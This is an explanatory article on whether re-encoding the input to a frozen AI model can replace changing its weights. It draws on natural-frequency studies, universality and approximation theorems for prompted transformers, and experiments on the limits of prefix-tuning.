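# Changing the input or changing the model: when re-encoding what a frozen AI model receives can replace changing its weights

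## What it means to change the input and to change the model

A trained AI model's output depends on its input and its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one input to the next. Someone who wants the model to behave differently can change the input by rewording a question, adding a few solved examples or writing the data in another notation. They can also change the weights by training the model further. Researchers disagree about how far a better input can replace a change of weights. Some hold that the right input can make a model do anything, some that inputs only select abilities the model gained in training, and some that the two kinds of change are really the same.

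### Counts instead of percentages

Psychologists have studied a human version of the question. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems that required revising a probability given new evidence. None of the students knew Bayes' theorem, the rule for doing this. In one problem, a forty-year-old woman who goes for routine breast screening has a 1% probability of having cancer. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%; if she does not, it is 9.6%. The students had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, which is 7.8%. In an earlier study by David Eddy, 95 of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70% and 80%.

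The same problem can be put in counts. Ten of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The solver then only has to divide 8 by 8 + 95. Students solved 16% of the problems by a Bayesian method with percentages and 46% with counts, though nobody had taught them anything in between. A solution counted only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid way to reach it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage warned against concluding that a system cannot multiply because it produces garbage when given Roman numerals, since it may multiply well in another notation.

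Part of the gain comes from arithmetic that the experimenters had already done. To write "95 out of every 990", they multiplied 990 by 9.6%, so the student didn't have to. But counts also helped when they saved no arithmetic. In a shorter version of each problem, students got just two numbers, either as percentages (10.3% of women test positive, 0.8% test positive and have cancer) or as counts (103 and 8 in every 1,000). Both formats left the same single step, putting one number over the other, yet students solved 28% of the problems with percentages and 50% with counts. The whole numbers, or the question "how many of these women", seem to help too.

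Later studies also found that counts help, but with lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed the advantage of counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the averages from that meta-analysis as 4% correct with probabilities and still only 24% with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of their own participants had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating, and so lost the advantage.

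People learn while they read, which is an important limit on using them as an analogy for AI. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students used Bayesian methods on 30% of the problems in their first session and 38% in their second, without feedback. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review training studies in which people learned to solve such problems in either format and kept the skill, and they argue that a privileged format cannot by itself explain competence. Changing the input people receive therefore tends to change the people somewhat too. A frozen model, one whose weights an experimenter holds fixed while varying its inputs, has the same weights on the hundredth problem as on the first. It can benefit from earlier problems only if they are still in its context, which is all the input available to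 it when it produces its next output.

### The model as a function

A model can be written as a function f with weights w, whose output for an input x is f(x; w). An input-side intervention keeps w fixed and replaces x with g(x), so the output becomes f(g(x); w). A model-side intervention replaces w with different weights w′ or changes the architecture, which is the arrangement of computations that use the weights. The function g, called the encoder, turns the original problem into the form the model receives. The encoder may be a program, a tokenizer, another network or a person who rewrites the question. One of the simplest encoders places a fixed instruction p before every question, so that g(x) = [p; x].

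Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, survey methods of this form and describe them as fitting the task to the model, whereas ordinary training fits the model to the task. Their formula also includes a map applied to the model's output. For example, if an image classifier was trained on everyday photographs, an engineer can learn a pattern of pixels that, when added to medical scans, makes the classifier's existing features respond in a useful way. The classifier will still output labels for everyday objects, so a second map has to turn those labels into diagnoses. With language models, the output map often leaves the text unchanged or is a small program that extracts the answer from it.

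For language models, f is nearly always a transformer. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The way it splits a string is called the string's tokenization. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding, which it looks up in a table that is part of the weights. After this, the model computes only with vectors.

A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, in two steps per layer. The first step, attention, mixes information between positions. The model multiplies the current vectors by weight matrices to compute a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it may draw on. It scores the query against every key, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V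 hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Each layer runs several of these attention "heads" in parallel. The second step, feed-forward, takes each position's vector separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the context, and the process repeats.

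A prompt can influence later positions only through attention, because no other step moves information between positions. The weights determine how the model computes queries, keys and values, and the particular ones it computes depend on the context.

### From rewording to retraining

The interventions form a rough scale, from changes any user can make by typing to changes that require a private copy of the model.

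| Intervention | What changes | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording, reformatting | The text of the question or instruction | Ordinary use of the model |
| Re-encoding the data | Notation, order, units or tokenization | Ordinary use; for tokenization, control of the tokenizer |
| Examples in the context | Solved cases placed before the question | Ordinary use and some examples |
| Searched hard prompt | Ordinary tokens that a program selects by trial against data | Many runs of the model |
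| Soft prompt | Learned vectors placed before the embedded input | Access to the embedding layer, and training |
| Trained embeddings | The vectors that chosen tokens turn into | Write access to the embedding table, and training |
| Prefix-tuning | Learned vectors placed before the input at every layer | Access to every layer, and training |
| Adapters, LoRA | Small added modules or matrices inside the layers | Access to the model's interior, and training |
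| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | A complete copy of the model, and training |

A hard prompt is a prompt made of ordinary tokens. Researchers call it in-context learning when examples in the context improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a trained model's weights, usually by comparing its outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W.

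The division between input and model blurs in the middle of the table. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced soft prompts in their simplest form, as a few extra vectors placed before the embedded input. The same kind of training procedure that sets weights adjusts these vectors, while every original weight stays frozen. The vectors enter the model where tokens do, and the model processes them the same way, but they need not correspond to any token. In the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, a soft prompt five positions long has 20,480 adjustable numbers, or 4,096 per position, whereas a hard prompt has one choice from the vocabulary per position.

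Trained embeddings are a borderline case because the embedding table belongs to w, so editing it is by definition a change to the model, but the edit only alters the vectors that certain tokens become. An encoder placed just after the table could do the same. Lester and colleagues note that a soft prompt can be seen as a fixed string of special tokens whose embeddings are the only ones that can be trained. Retraining the embedding of a word already in use is different, because it changes what the model receives from every text containing that word, with or without the prompt.

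Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, described their learned vectors as "virtual tokens" that the real tokens can attend to, but they set the vectors separately at every layer instead of letting the model compute the deeper ones from those at the first layer. They ranked this as more expressive than using free vectors only at the input, which can itself do everything a discrete prompt can and more.

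He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed with a little algebra how close this comes to editing the model. Let h be the output of an attention head without the prefix. The prefix adds some keys P_k and values P_v. Since softmax hands out shares that sum to one, whatever share λ goes to the prefix comes off the rest, and the new output is

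(1 − λ)h + λΔh, with Δh = softmax(xW_qP_kᵀ)P_v,

where x is the vector at the current position and W_q the frozen matrix that makes queries. Now give W_qP_kᵀ the name W₁ and P_v the name W₂. Then Δh = softmax(xW₁)W₂, which is a small two-layer network with one hidden unit for each prefix vector. An adapter, a module that engineers insert between a model's layers and train while freezing the rest, has almost the same form. The main difference in the formula is that an adapter adds its term to h outright, while a prefix mixes its term in and scales h down (h itself survives in the sum, which limits what a prefix can achieve). *HyperPELT* (2022) accordingly treats prefix vectors as approximately weights of the model.

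The algebra does not settle the classification, though, because the keys and values of ordinary prompts enter the same sum. The difference is that the model must compute an ordinary prompt's keys and values from actual tokens, so they are limited to combinations that some text produces. The literature classifies soft prompts and prefixes both ways. Ye and colleagues group them with in-context learning, as manipulations of a fixed model's inputs, whereas *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists them beside LoRA as parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It seems best to count them as input-side, since the original weights don't change, but success with a soft prompt does not show that a text prompt could have done as well.

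### Why the encoder has to be weak

Nothing so far prevents the encoder g from being more capable than the model f. Suppose the task is to factor large numbers, and g factors each number and writes the result into the prompt. Any model that can copy text will then give the correct answer. With an unrestricted encoder, it is true that the right input can make a frozen model do anything, but we learn almost nothing about the model from this.

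In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson examined the same trick in a philosophical setting. Some philosophers had argued that a waterfall can count as computing anything. Its physics maps starting states to final states one to one, so with suitable labels for those states the map can stand for any reshuffling, including one that represents a program for playing chess. To get a chess move out of the waterfall, someone would need an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into a starting state and reads a good move off the final state. Aaronson argued that this procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself and make no essential use of the water. He conjectured that for any chess algorithm that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that does not and that needs similar time and memory.

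Complexity theorists meet this difficulty whenever they compare problems by translating one into another. A translator strong enough to solve the original problem can do so and then output a ready-made question known to have the same answer, in which case the translation shows nothing about how the two problems are related. Theorists therefore require translators to be too weak to solve the problems they compare. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates Aaronson's similar point that a claimed equivalence between a waterfall and chess has substance only if someone can demonstrate it using methods that could not solve the chess problem on their own.

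The same rule applies to f(g(x)). A prompt fixed in advance passes fairly easily when the questions are new and numerous, because it cannot contain all the answers, though it may contain much of the method for finding them. An encoder that inspects each question before rewriting it deserves more suspicion, and researchers have to test whether it solves the task in the process. Most real encoders fall somewhere between the two. For example, the psychologists who wrote "95 out of every 990" had done some of the multiplication but left the last inference to the student.

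### Usable information

The students did better with counts even though the counts contained no new information about the answer. In Claude Shannon's theory, the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about some quantity Y. The data-processing inequality states that computing on X cannot raise it, so I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. An encoder with access only to x therefore cannot give the model any information about the answer that x did not already contain.

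Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, removed that assumption. They start from a set V of prediction rules that a given reader is able to use. Each rule takes an observation, or no observation at all, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The set must also let the reader ignore the observation. A rule pays −log of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be true, so confident mistakes cost a lot. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average cost that any rule in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest when it sees nothing. The usable information is the saving:

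I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information again.

Encrypted text shows how much Shannon information and usable information can differ. Suppose an intercepted message says either "attack" or "wait", each equally likely beforehand, and Y is which of them it says. Without the message, a reader can do no better than even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. A competent reader can learn Y for certain from the decrypted text, so the usable information is one bit. A reader who cannot break the cipher still has even odds after seeing the encrypted text, so the usable information is zero, even though the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message completely. Xu and colleagues make this point with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Decryption adds no Shannon information but raises the usable information from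 about zero.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) proves an extreme case. An encoder scrambles a random string X of n bits with a one-way permutation, a one-to-one function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The original and the scrambled string each carry all n bits of information about X. The reader's task is to determine whether the number of ones in a randomly chosen subset of X's positions is odd or even. With the original string, this takes a number of steps proportional to n. With the scrambled one, no reader limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n) can do noticeably better than a coin toss once n is large. The proof relies on the standard assumption that such permutations exist. It shows that an encoder that needs little computation can ruin a text for its reader, and that no such encoder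 can repair the damage without a key.

Transforming data can increase the information a model can use. Xu and colleagues say that this violates the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says that it does not, because a transformation makes existing information more usable and creates none. The disagreement is only about wording, since the mathematics is the same in both. The inequality holds for Shannon information, but usable information does not obey an equivalent inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study how much structure a learner with limited computation can absorb from data into its weights. They find that deterministic processing can increase this too, so the form of the data also matters when changing the model.

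H_V takes the best rule in V for each encoding. If V is a network with all possible settings of its weights, a choice *Data Checklist* allows, then "usable" means usable by a copy of the network fine-tuned on that encoding. A frozen model has only one setting of its weights, which hasn't been tuned on the encoding, so it may get much less out of the same text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the measure to how people present content to AI agents, notes that in individual cases the model may even do worse than if it had ignored the input. An input-side method therefore has to find an encoding that this particular f can use.

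### Four meanings of "substitute"

Someone who reports that a prompt replaced fine-tuning may mean any of four things, and they come apart in practice.

The weakest claim is that changing the input can match changing the weights on a single task. Lester and colleagues found this for soft prompts in 2021. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, a frozen model with 11 billion weights and a trained prompt for each task matched the same model with all its weights tuned. Li and Liang found that prefixes were about as good as fine-tuning for turning tables into sentences and slightly worse for summarizing news, where the prefix scored 36.05 and fine-tuning 37.25 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

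A much stronger claim is that for every task fine-tuning could teach the model, some input would get the frozen model to do it. Individual successes can't establish this, however many there are. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed an input that works. Theorems about what a frozen transformer can compute are therefore more relevant here than they would be in a dispute over one benchmark.

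Changing the input instead of the weights saves a lot of storage but can save only a little training time. A short soft prompt requires storing 20,480 numbers per task, compared with 11 billion for a tuned copy of the model. In Li and Liang's table experiments, one pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours for a prefix and about 0.3 for full fine-tuning. Unlike a change of weights, a prompt also takes up room in the context and adds computation on every use, because the model has to attend to it.

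Finally, a weight change stays with the model wherever someone copies or runs it, whereas a prompt works only while it is in the context. Li and Liang counted this impermanence as an advantage, since one unmodified model can serve many users at once, each with a separate prefix trained only on that user's data. It is a weakness for someone who wants a model to refuse certain requests, because whoever controls the input can leave the prompt out.

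## The view that the right input can make a frozen model do anything

The best argument for this view comes from ordinary computers. A processor's circuits stay the same whether it is playing chess or adding up a payroll, because the program reaches it as input. Alan Turing worked out the idea in 1936, before such computers existed. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Machines for different tasks, such as adding and sorting, have different tables.

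Turing showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can imitate all the others. Without changing its own table, it reads a description of another machine and that machine's input from its tape, then works through the steps the other machine would take. A universal machine that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009 has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has only 30 entries. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a universal machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can, given enough time and tape.

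In the notation f(x; w), the rule table corresponds to the weights w and the tape to the input x. If a frozen model is universal in this sense, it can already compute, with a suitable prompt, any function that changing its weights would let it compute. This leaves open whether a transformer can be universal, and whether any of the transformers people train are.

### A transformer that runs programs

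*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right finite prompt. The transformer is the same for every function, and the prompt depends only on the function, so one prompt works for every input, however long.

Qiu and colleagues' transformer is an interpreter for a small programming language. Its programs act on two tapes of zeros and ones and use seven kinds of instruction: halt, move a head left, move it right, write a 0, write a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0, and jump if it holds a 1. The prompt is the program, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. A jump can cover any distance, so a separate token for each distance would make the alphabet infinite. They instead write the distance as a row of plus or minus tokens, one for each instruction to move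 past.

The model then generates a record of the run, with one or more tokens per instruction, which is its only memory of what has happened on the tapes. To locate a head, for example, the model has to subtract the number of left moves in the record from the number of right moves. Attention produces averages rather than sums, so Qiu and colleagues use a normalization step to cancel the division in the average. The tokenizer writes the input in the same form, as the record of an imaginary program that has just put it on the first tape and jumped back to the start.

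This construction passes the test for a weak encoder. The prompt is fixed in advance, and the tokenizer and the routine that reads the answer out of the record run in time proportional to the length of the input and the output. Many functions provably take longer than that to compute, so the prompted model has to do the computing.

The model needs the intermediate steps to do this. A transformer that must answer at once makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that such a transformer cannot determine, for strings of every length, whether the number of ones is odd or even. This limit disappears when the model can write as many tokens as it needs. To compute a function that takes a Turing machine t steps, the prompted model writes on the order of t log t tokens, whereas transformers built separately for each function write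 on the order of t. Weights built for one function would save little more than a logarithmic factor, although a long program can add a large constant.

The result also depends on the weights, which Qiu and colleagues chose by hand to make the network an interpreter. They simplified attention so that it goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, and they let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the run. The theorem does not imply that training on text produces such weights, and a trained model may well not be controllable in this way.

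### Running a universal machine on Gemini

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested a model that already existed. They started from a Lag system, an old model of computation that resembles text generation. At each step, a Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, finds the rule that matches them, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. They proved that a Lag system that reads only two symbols at a time can simulate any Turing machine, and they translated the 15-state universal machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols.

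They put the rules into a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request, and gave it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, along with two symbols at a time. They set the model to always pick the most probable token, so the same input always gave the same output. They experimented until they had a prompt with which Gemini produced the right output for all 2,027 rules, and they checked each one. Since the system has no other rules, the prompted model can simulate the universal machine on any input if someone keeps calling it.

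The loop that calls the model matters a good deal, however. It stores the string, moves the two-symbol window along it, and appends each output to the far end, which may be thousands of symbols from where ordinary text generation would put it. Gemini only looks up one rule at a time. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that, with the same kind of loop, a plain table of which symbols follow which short sequences can simulate any Turing machine, and language models of that type are much older than transformers. But such a table has the rules built in, whereas Gemini got them from its prompt. Gemini followed 2,027 unfamiliar rules without a mistake, though nobody had prepared it for the task, which is good evidence that a prompt can supply a procedure, if a very simple one.

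This method is also extremely slow. By the formulas in the proof, for a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one cell left takes 200 calls to the model, and moving it one cell right takes 980,400.

### Approximating a function with a prompt

For many tasks, such as estimating a price or grading a photograph, nobody has a program to put in the prompt, and a close answer is good enough. Mathematicians treat these as approximation problems. By a classical result from 1989, a network with one hidden layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded region, if it is wide enough and has the right weights. The corresponding question for prompts is whether every such function has a prompt that brings a model with fixed weights close to it.

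Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, gave the first positive answer. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many possible functions. For example, if the input and output are each a single number between 0 and 1, rounded to ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ functions. They number the functions, construct a transformer that can carry out every one of them, and use the prompt to specify the number of the one they want. This is a rather weak form of the claim, because the prompt only selects among functions that are already in the weights. A finer grid also requires a deeper model.

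Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, removed both defects. In their construction, each prefix vector holds a point and the target function's value at that point. A single attention head averages the values, giving most weight to the points nearest the query. The same weights work for every function at any precision, and greater precision requires a longer prefix instead of a larger model. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length, though a variant needs only three.

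In his Oxford thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov says he had wanted to prove the opposite. He looked for two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts, and found none. He had already proved that a prefix cannot change how the input positions divide their attention among themselves. The construction doesn't need to change that, since each input position can attend to the prefix instead. He and his colleagues later extended the result to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention.

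For inputs on an eight-dimensional sphere, the smallest case the theorem covers, Petrov's bound on the prefix length grows as the error to the power −378. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, which is more than 10¹¹³. By his estimate, halving the error in ordinary training would multiply the number of weights by 256. He points out that the bound may be far too pessimistic, and nobody knows how much shorter the prefix could be. He also thinks training on real data is highly unlikely to produce the weights used for the sequence version.

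### A network with random weights

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, no longer need special weights. Their network has one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward step. They draw its weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and never train them. With probability one, the resulting network can approximate any Hölder function to any precision once a suitable soft prompt precedes the query. A function f is Hölder if there are constants L and α, with α greater than 0 and at most 1, such that

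|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|^α

for all x and y. With α = 1 this simply limits how steep the function can be. The inputs must lie on a smooth, bounded surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

The proof uses a resemblance between attention and a statistical method that Nadaraya and Watson published in 1964. Suppose someone knows the values y₁, …, yₙ of a function at sample points x₁, …, xₙ. The method estimates the function at a new point x by a weighted average:

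Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²) yᵢ / Σ exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²).

A sample's weight shrinks toward zero as its distance from x grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. Statisticians call the exponential term a Gaussian kernel. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights, since softmax gives position i the weight exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ is its score. The two averages are therefore equal if the i-th prompt vector has the score −|x − xᵢ|²/2h² and the value yᵢ.

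These scores contain the square of the query x, whereas the scores that a query gives to fixed prompt vectors can only be linear in it. Multiplying out the square solves the problem:

−|x − xᵢ|²/2h² = −|x|²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h².

The first term on the right is the same for every sample, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The second is linear in x. The third does not depend on x, and attention can produce it because the embedding attaches a constant 1 to the query.

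In Hsu and Lai's construction, each prompt vector pᵢ must satisfy d + 2 equations, where d is the number of coordinates in x. The first d make the part of the score that varies with the query equal to x·xᵢ/h², the next sets the constant part to −|xᵢ|²/2h² + β, and the last sets the value to yᵢ. The frozen weights supply the coefficients, and the unknowns are the entries of pᵢ, whose number equals the network's width. Random weights make the equations independent with probability one, much as three random arrows in space almost never lie in one plane, so a solution exists if the network is at least d + 2 wide. Hsu and Lai take the shortest solution. They include β because the query also attends to itself, which adds a term the kernel average doesn't have. Raising every prompt vector's score by β shrinks that term's relative weight by a factor of e^β.

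For f(x) = x², with sample points 0, 1 and 2 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the prompt consists of three vectors. We assume β is large enough that the query's attention to itself can be ignored, and we leave β out of the scores because it cancels. For the query 1.2, the head computes the following.

| Sample point | Value | Score | exp(score) | Share of attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.5% |
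| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 16.44 | 73.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.95 | 22.1% |

The output is 0.734 × 1 + 0.221 × 4, or about 1.62, while the true value is 1.44. The output is too high because the point at 2, whose value is 4, gets more than a fifth of the attention. More samples and a narrower bandwidth correct this. With 21 points spaced 0.1 apart and a bandwidth of 0.05, the same query gives 1.442.

The prompt is a table of sample points, and the network interpolates between them. Random weights contain no information about squares or any other function, so everything the network outputs about f comes from the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt has to know f at the sample points but not at the query, so the encoder does not solve each question in advance. Still, the frozen network does little more than compute a weighted average.

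A precise answer needs a long prompt. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected squared error falls as n^(−2α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and d is now the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie. If α = 1, cutting this error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors when d = 1 and a million times as many when d = 10. No method that learns such functions from n noisy samples, including training the weights, can guarantee a faster rate. But a trained network needs the samples only during training, while a prompted one needs them in its context for every query.

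The vectors also have to be long. A narrow bandwidth requires scores that change steeply with the query, and when the weights are fixed, only long vectors can produce them. In the basic version of the theorem, the bound on their length grows as n^(2/(2α + d)), so with α = 1 and one dimension, using 1,000 times as many samples raises the bound 100-fold. A wider network with random attention weights reduces this growth. If the embedding and output weights are random too, widening helps only up to a point, after which the vectors have to grow again to outweigh the query's attention to itself. Petrov's construction also needs long vectors, and Petrov notes that the normalization layers in real transformers interfere with scaling inputs like this.

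Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a noisy function on the surface of a sphere, using a network of width 256. The prompts they computed did almost as well as the kernel average they approximate. They also trained the attention weights with no prompt, and more samples did not reduce the error. A single attention head given a single token can only compute a linear function of it plus a constant, whatever its weights. So in this network, a prompt does something that no change of weights can do alone. But training the weights around a fixed random prompt worked at least as well as training the prompt around fixed random weights, so the gain seems to come largely from having extra positions to attend to.

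When Hsu and Lai made the embedding and output weights random as well, training failed to find a useful prompt, although the formula still gave one. A suitable input can therefore exist even when training fails to find it. Hsu and Lai also leave open whether the theorem still holds for networks with feed-forward steps, normalization and several layers, as language models have. Their prompts are also soft prompts, which may not correspond to any text.

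### Reprogramming trained classifiers

Several years before these theorems, experimenters had made frozen networks perform new tasks by changing their inputs. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They put a small image from a different task, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a wide frame of pixels, and trained the frame's pixels while keeping the classifier frozen. They also arbitrarily assigned new meanings to some of the old labels. When the task was to count white squares, "tench" meant one square and "goldfish" meant two.

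With one fixed frame per task, the classifiers counted squares almost perfectly, recognized more than nine in ten handwritten digits, and correctly classified well over half of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Elsayed and colleagues called the method adversarial because an attacker could use it to make someone else's model do a task its owner never intended.

Training the frame required access to the classifier's weights, to calculate how each pixel affected the output. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) instead adjusted the input pattern using only the model's responses, and repurposed image classifiers for medical tasks such as detecting diabetic eye disease. Soft prompts later applied much the same idea to language models.

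Elsayed and colleagues also tried to reprogram classifiers with random weights. Most did far worse on the digits than the trained ones, which suggests that the frames relied on features the trained networks had learned from photographs. Hsu and Lai cite more encouraging work from 2025, in which Wang and Lin trained prompts that got randomly initialized transformers to memorize finite datasets, though memorizing a dataset is easier than handling new images.

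## The view that inputs only select abilities training has put in place

The pixel frames that turned photograph classifiers into digit readers mostly failed on classifiers with random weights, as we would expect if an input can only bring out abilities that a model already has. On this view, a prompt selects which of its skills the model uses, and adding a skill that training did not give it requires changing the weights. Researchers have defended the view with a calculation about attention and an argument from probability theory.

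### What a prefix does to attention

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) made the calculation for prefix-tuning. A prefix can do everything that a soft prompt or a text prompt can, so the limits of a prefix also apply to any prompt placed before the text.

Take one attention head and one position in the text, and let s_j be the score that this position gives to position j. Softmax turns the scores into shares:

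a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_r),

where the sum runs over all the positions in the text. Now put one prefix vector in front, with score s₀. In the first layer, the text's own scores stay the same, because they depend only on the text and the frozen weights. The denominator gains a term:

a′_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₀) + Σ exp(s_r)).

If the prefix takes a share λ of the attention, then a′_j = (1 − λ)a_j, so every position in the text loses the same fraction of its attention. The ratio of the attention on position j to that on position k is still exp(s_j − s_k), which does not depend on s₀.

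Suppose the text has two tokens, and the exponentials of their scores are 6 and 4, so they get 0.6 and 0.4 of the attention. Adding a prefix vector whose score has an exponential of 10 takes half of the attention and leaves the tokens with 0.3 and 0.2. If the exponential is 190 instead, the tokens get 0.03 and 0.02. The first token always gets one and a half times as much attention as the second, whatever the prefix. Fine-tuning can reverse their order because it changes the matrices the model uses to compute the scores.

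The head's output then follows the formula of He and colleagues, which for a single prefix vector is

t′ = (1 − λ)t + λv₀,

where t is the output without the prefix and v₀ the value of the prefix vector. Petrov and colleagues used this formula to find what a prefix cannot do. The vector v₀ is the same for every text. The text influences only λ, which determines how far the output moves toward v₀. If the two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), then t is (0.6, 0.4), and a prefix vector with the value (0, 2) and half of the attention changes it to (0.3, 1.2). Another text, with t = (0.1, 0.9) and the same λ, ends up at (0.05, 1.45). Both outputs have moved halfway to the same point.

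A longer prefix has several values, and the output moves toward a weighted average of them. The weights can differ from one position in the text to another, so a prefix of n vectors can shift the output in up to n independent directions. The trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined made little use of these directions, because attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way regardless of the text. They suspect that prefixes are hard to train because each vector has to both attract attention and carry the right value. When they added a prefix to the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the relative attention within the text did not change and the output shifted in a constant direction, as the formula predicts.

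### Learning to sort the other way

To find out what this means for learning, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers whose skills they could control. The first had one layer with one attention head. They trained it to sort sequences of ten digits, each between 0 and 7, in ascending order, and it sorted 91% of new sequences without a mistake. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. After full fine-tuning, it sorted 85% of sequences correctly, but with a trained prefix of one vector, it sorted 0% correctly.

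The attention patterns explain the difference. Before writing the first digit of its answer, the original model attended mostly to the smallest digits in the input. Fine-tuning made it attend mostly to the largest ones. With the prefix instead, it still attended mostly to the zeros, and a longer prefix could not have reversed this pattern. However, the fine-tuned model lost its old skill, with its accuracy at ascending order falling to 0%.

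Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the task. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four attention heads on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model got each one right only about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to at least 90%.

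A fixed shift was enough because the heads had specialized. One attended first to the largest digits, one attended first to the smallest, and two went through the digits in order. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer works on all four answers in parallel, and that the shift determines which of them the feed-forward step passes on. Their plots of the layer's output fit this explanation. Without a prefix, the output at the end of the input had no visible relation to the answer the model was about to give, but with prefixes, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task.

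They then gave a deeper model the same training and tried ten-vector prefixes on two tasks it had not been trained on. One was to sort the digits in ascending order and add 1 to each, and the prefixed model got 93% right. The other was to replace every digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. A transformer with two layers and two heads can do this exactly, but the prefixed model got only 1% right. The task requires finding matching digits and counting them, which the model had not learned from any of its four training tasks.

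The 93% result means that "selecting" abilities can include combining them, since the prefix got the model to put together two of its four trained tasks. A model with thousands of skills has a very large number of possible combinations, many of which would look new to a user. Petrov and colleagues accept this, and add that a model that has learned a general procedure, such as fitting a line to examples, can apply it to new data in the prompt.

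### Weaker limits in deeper networks

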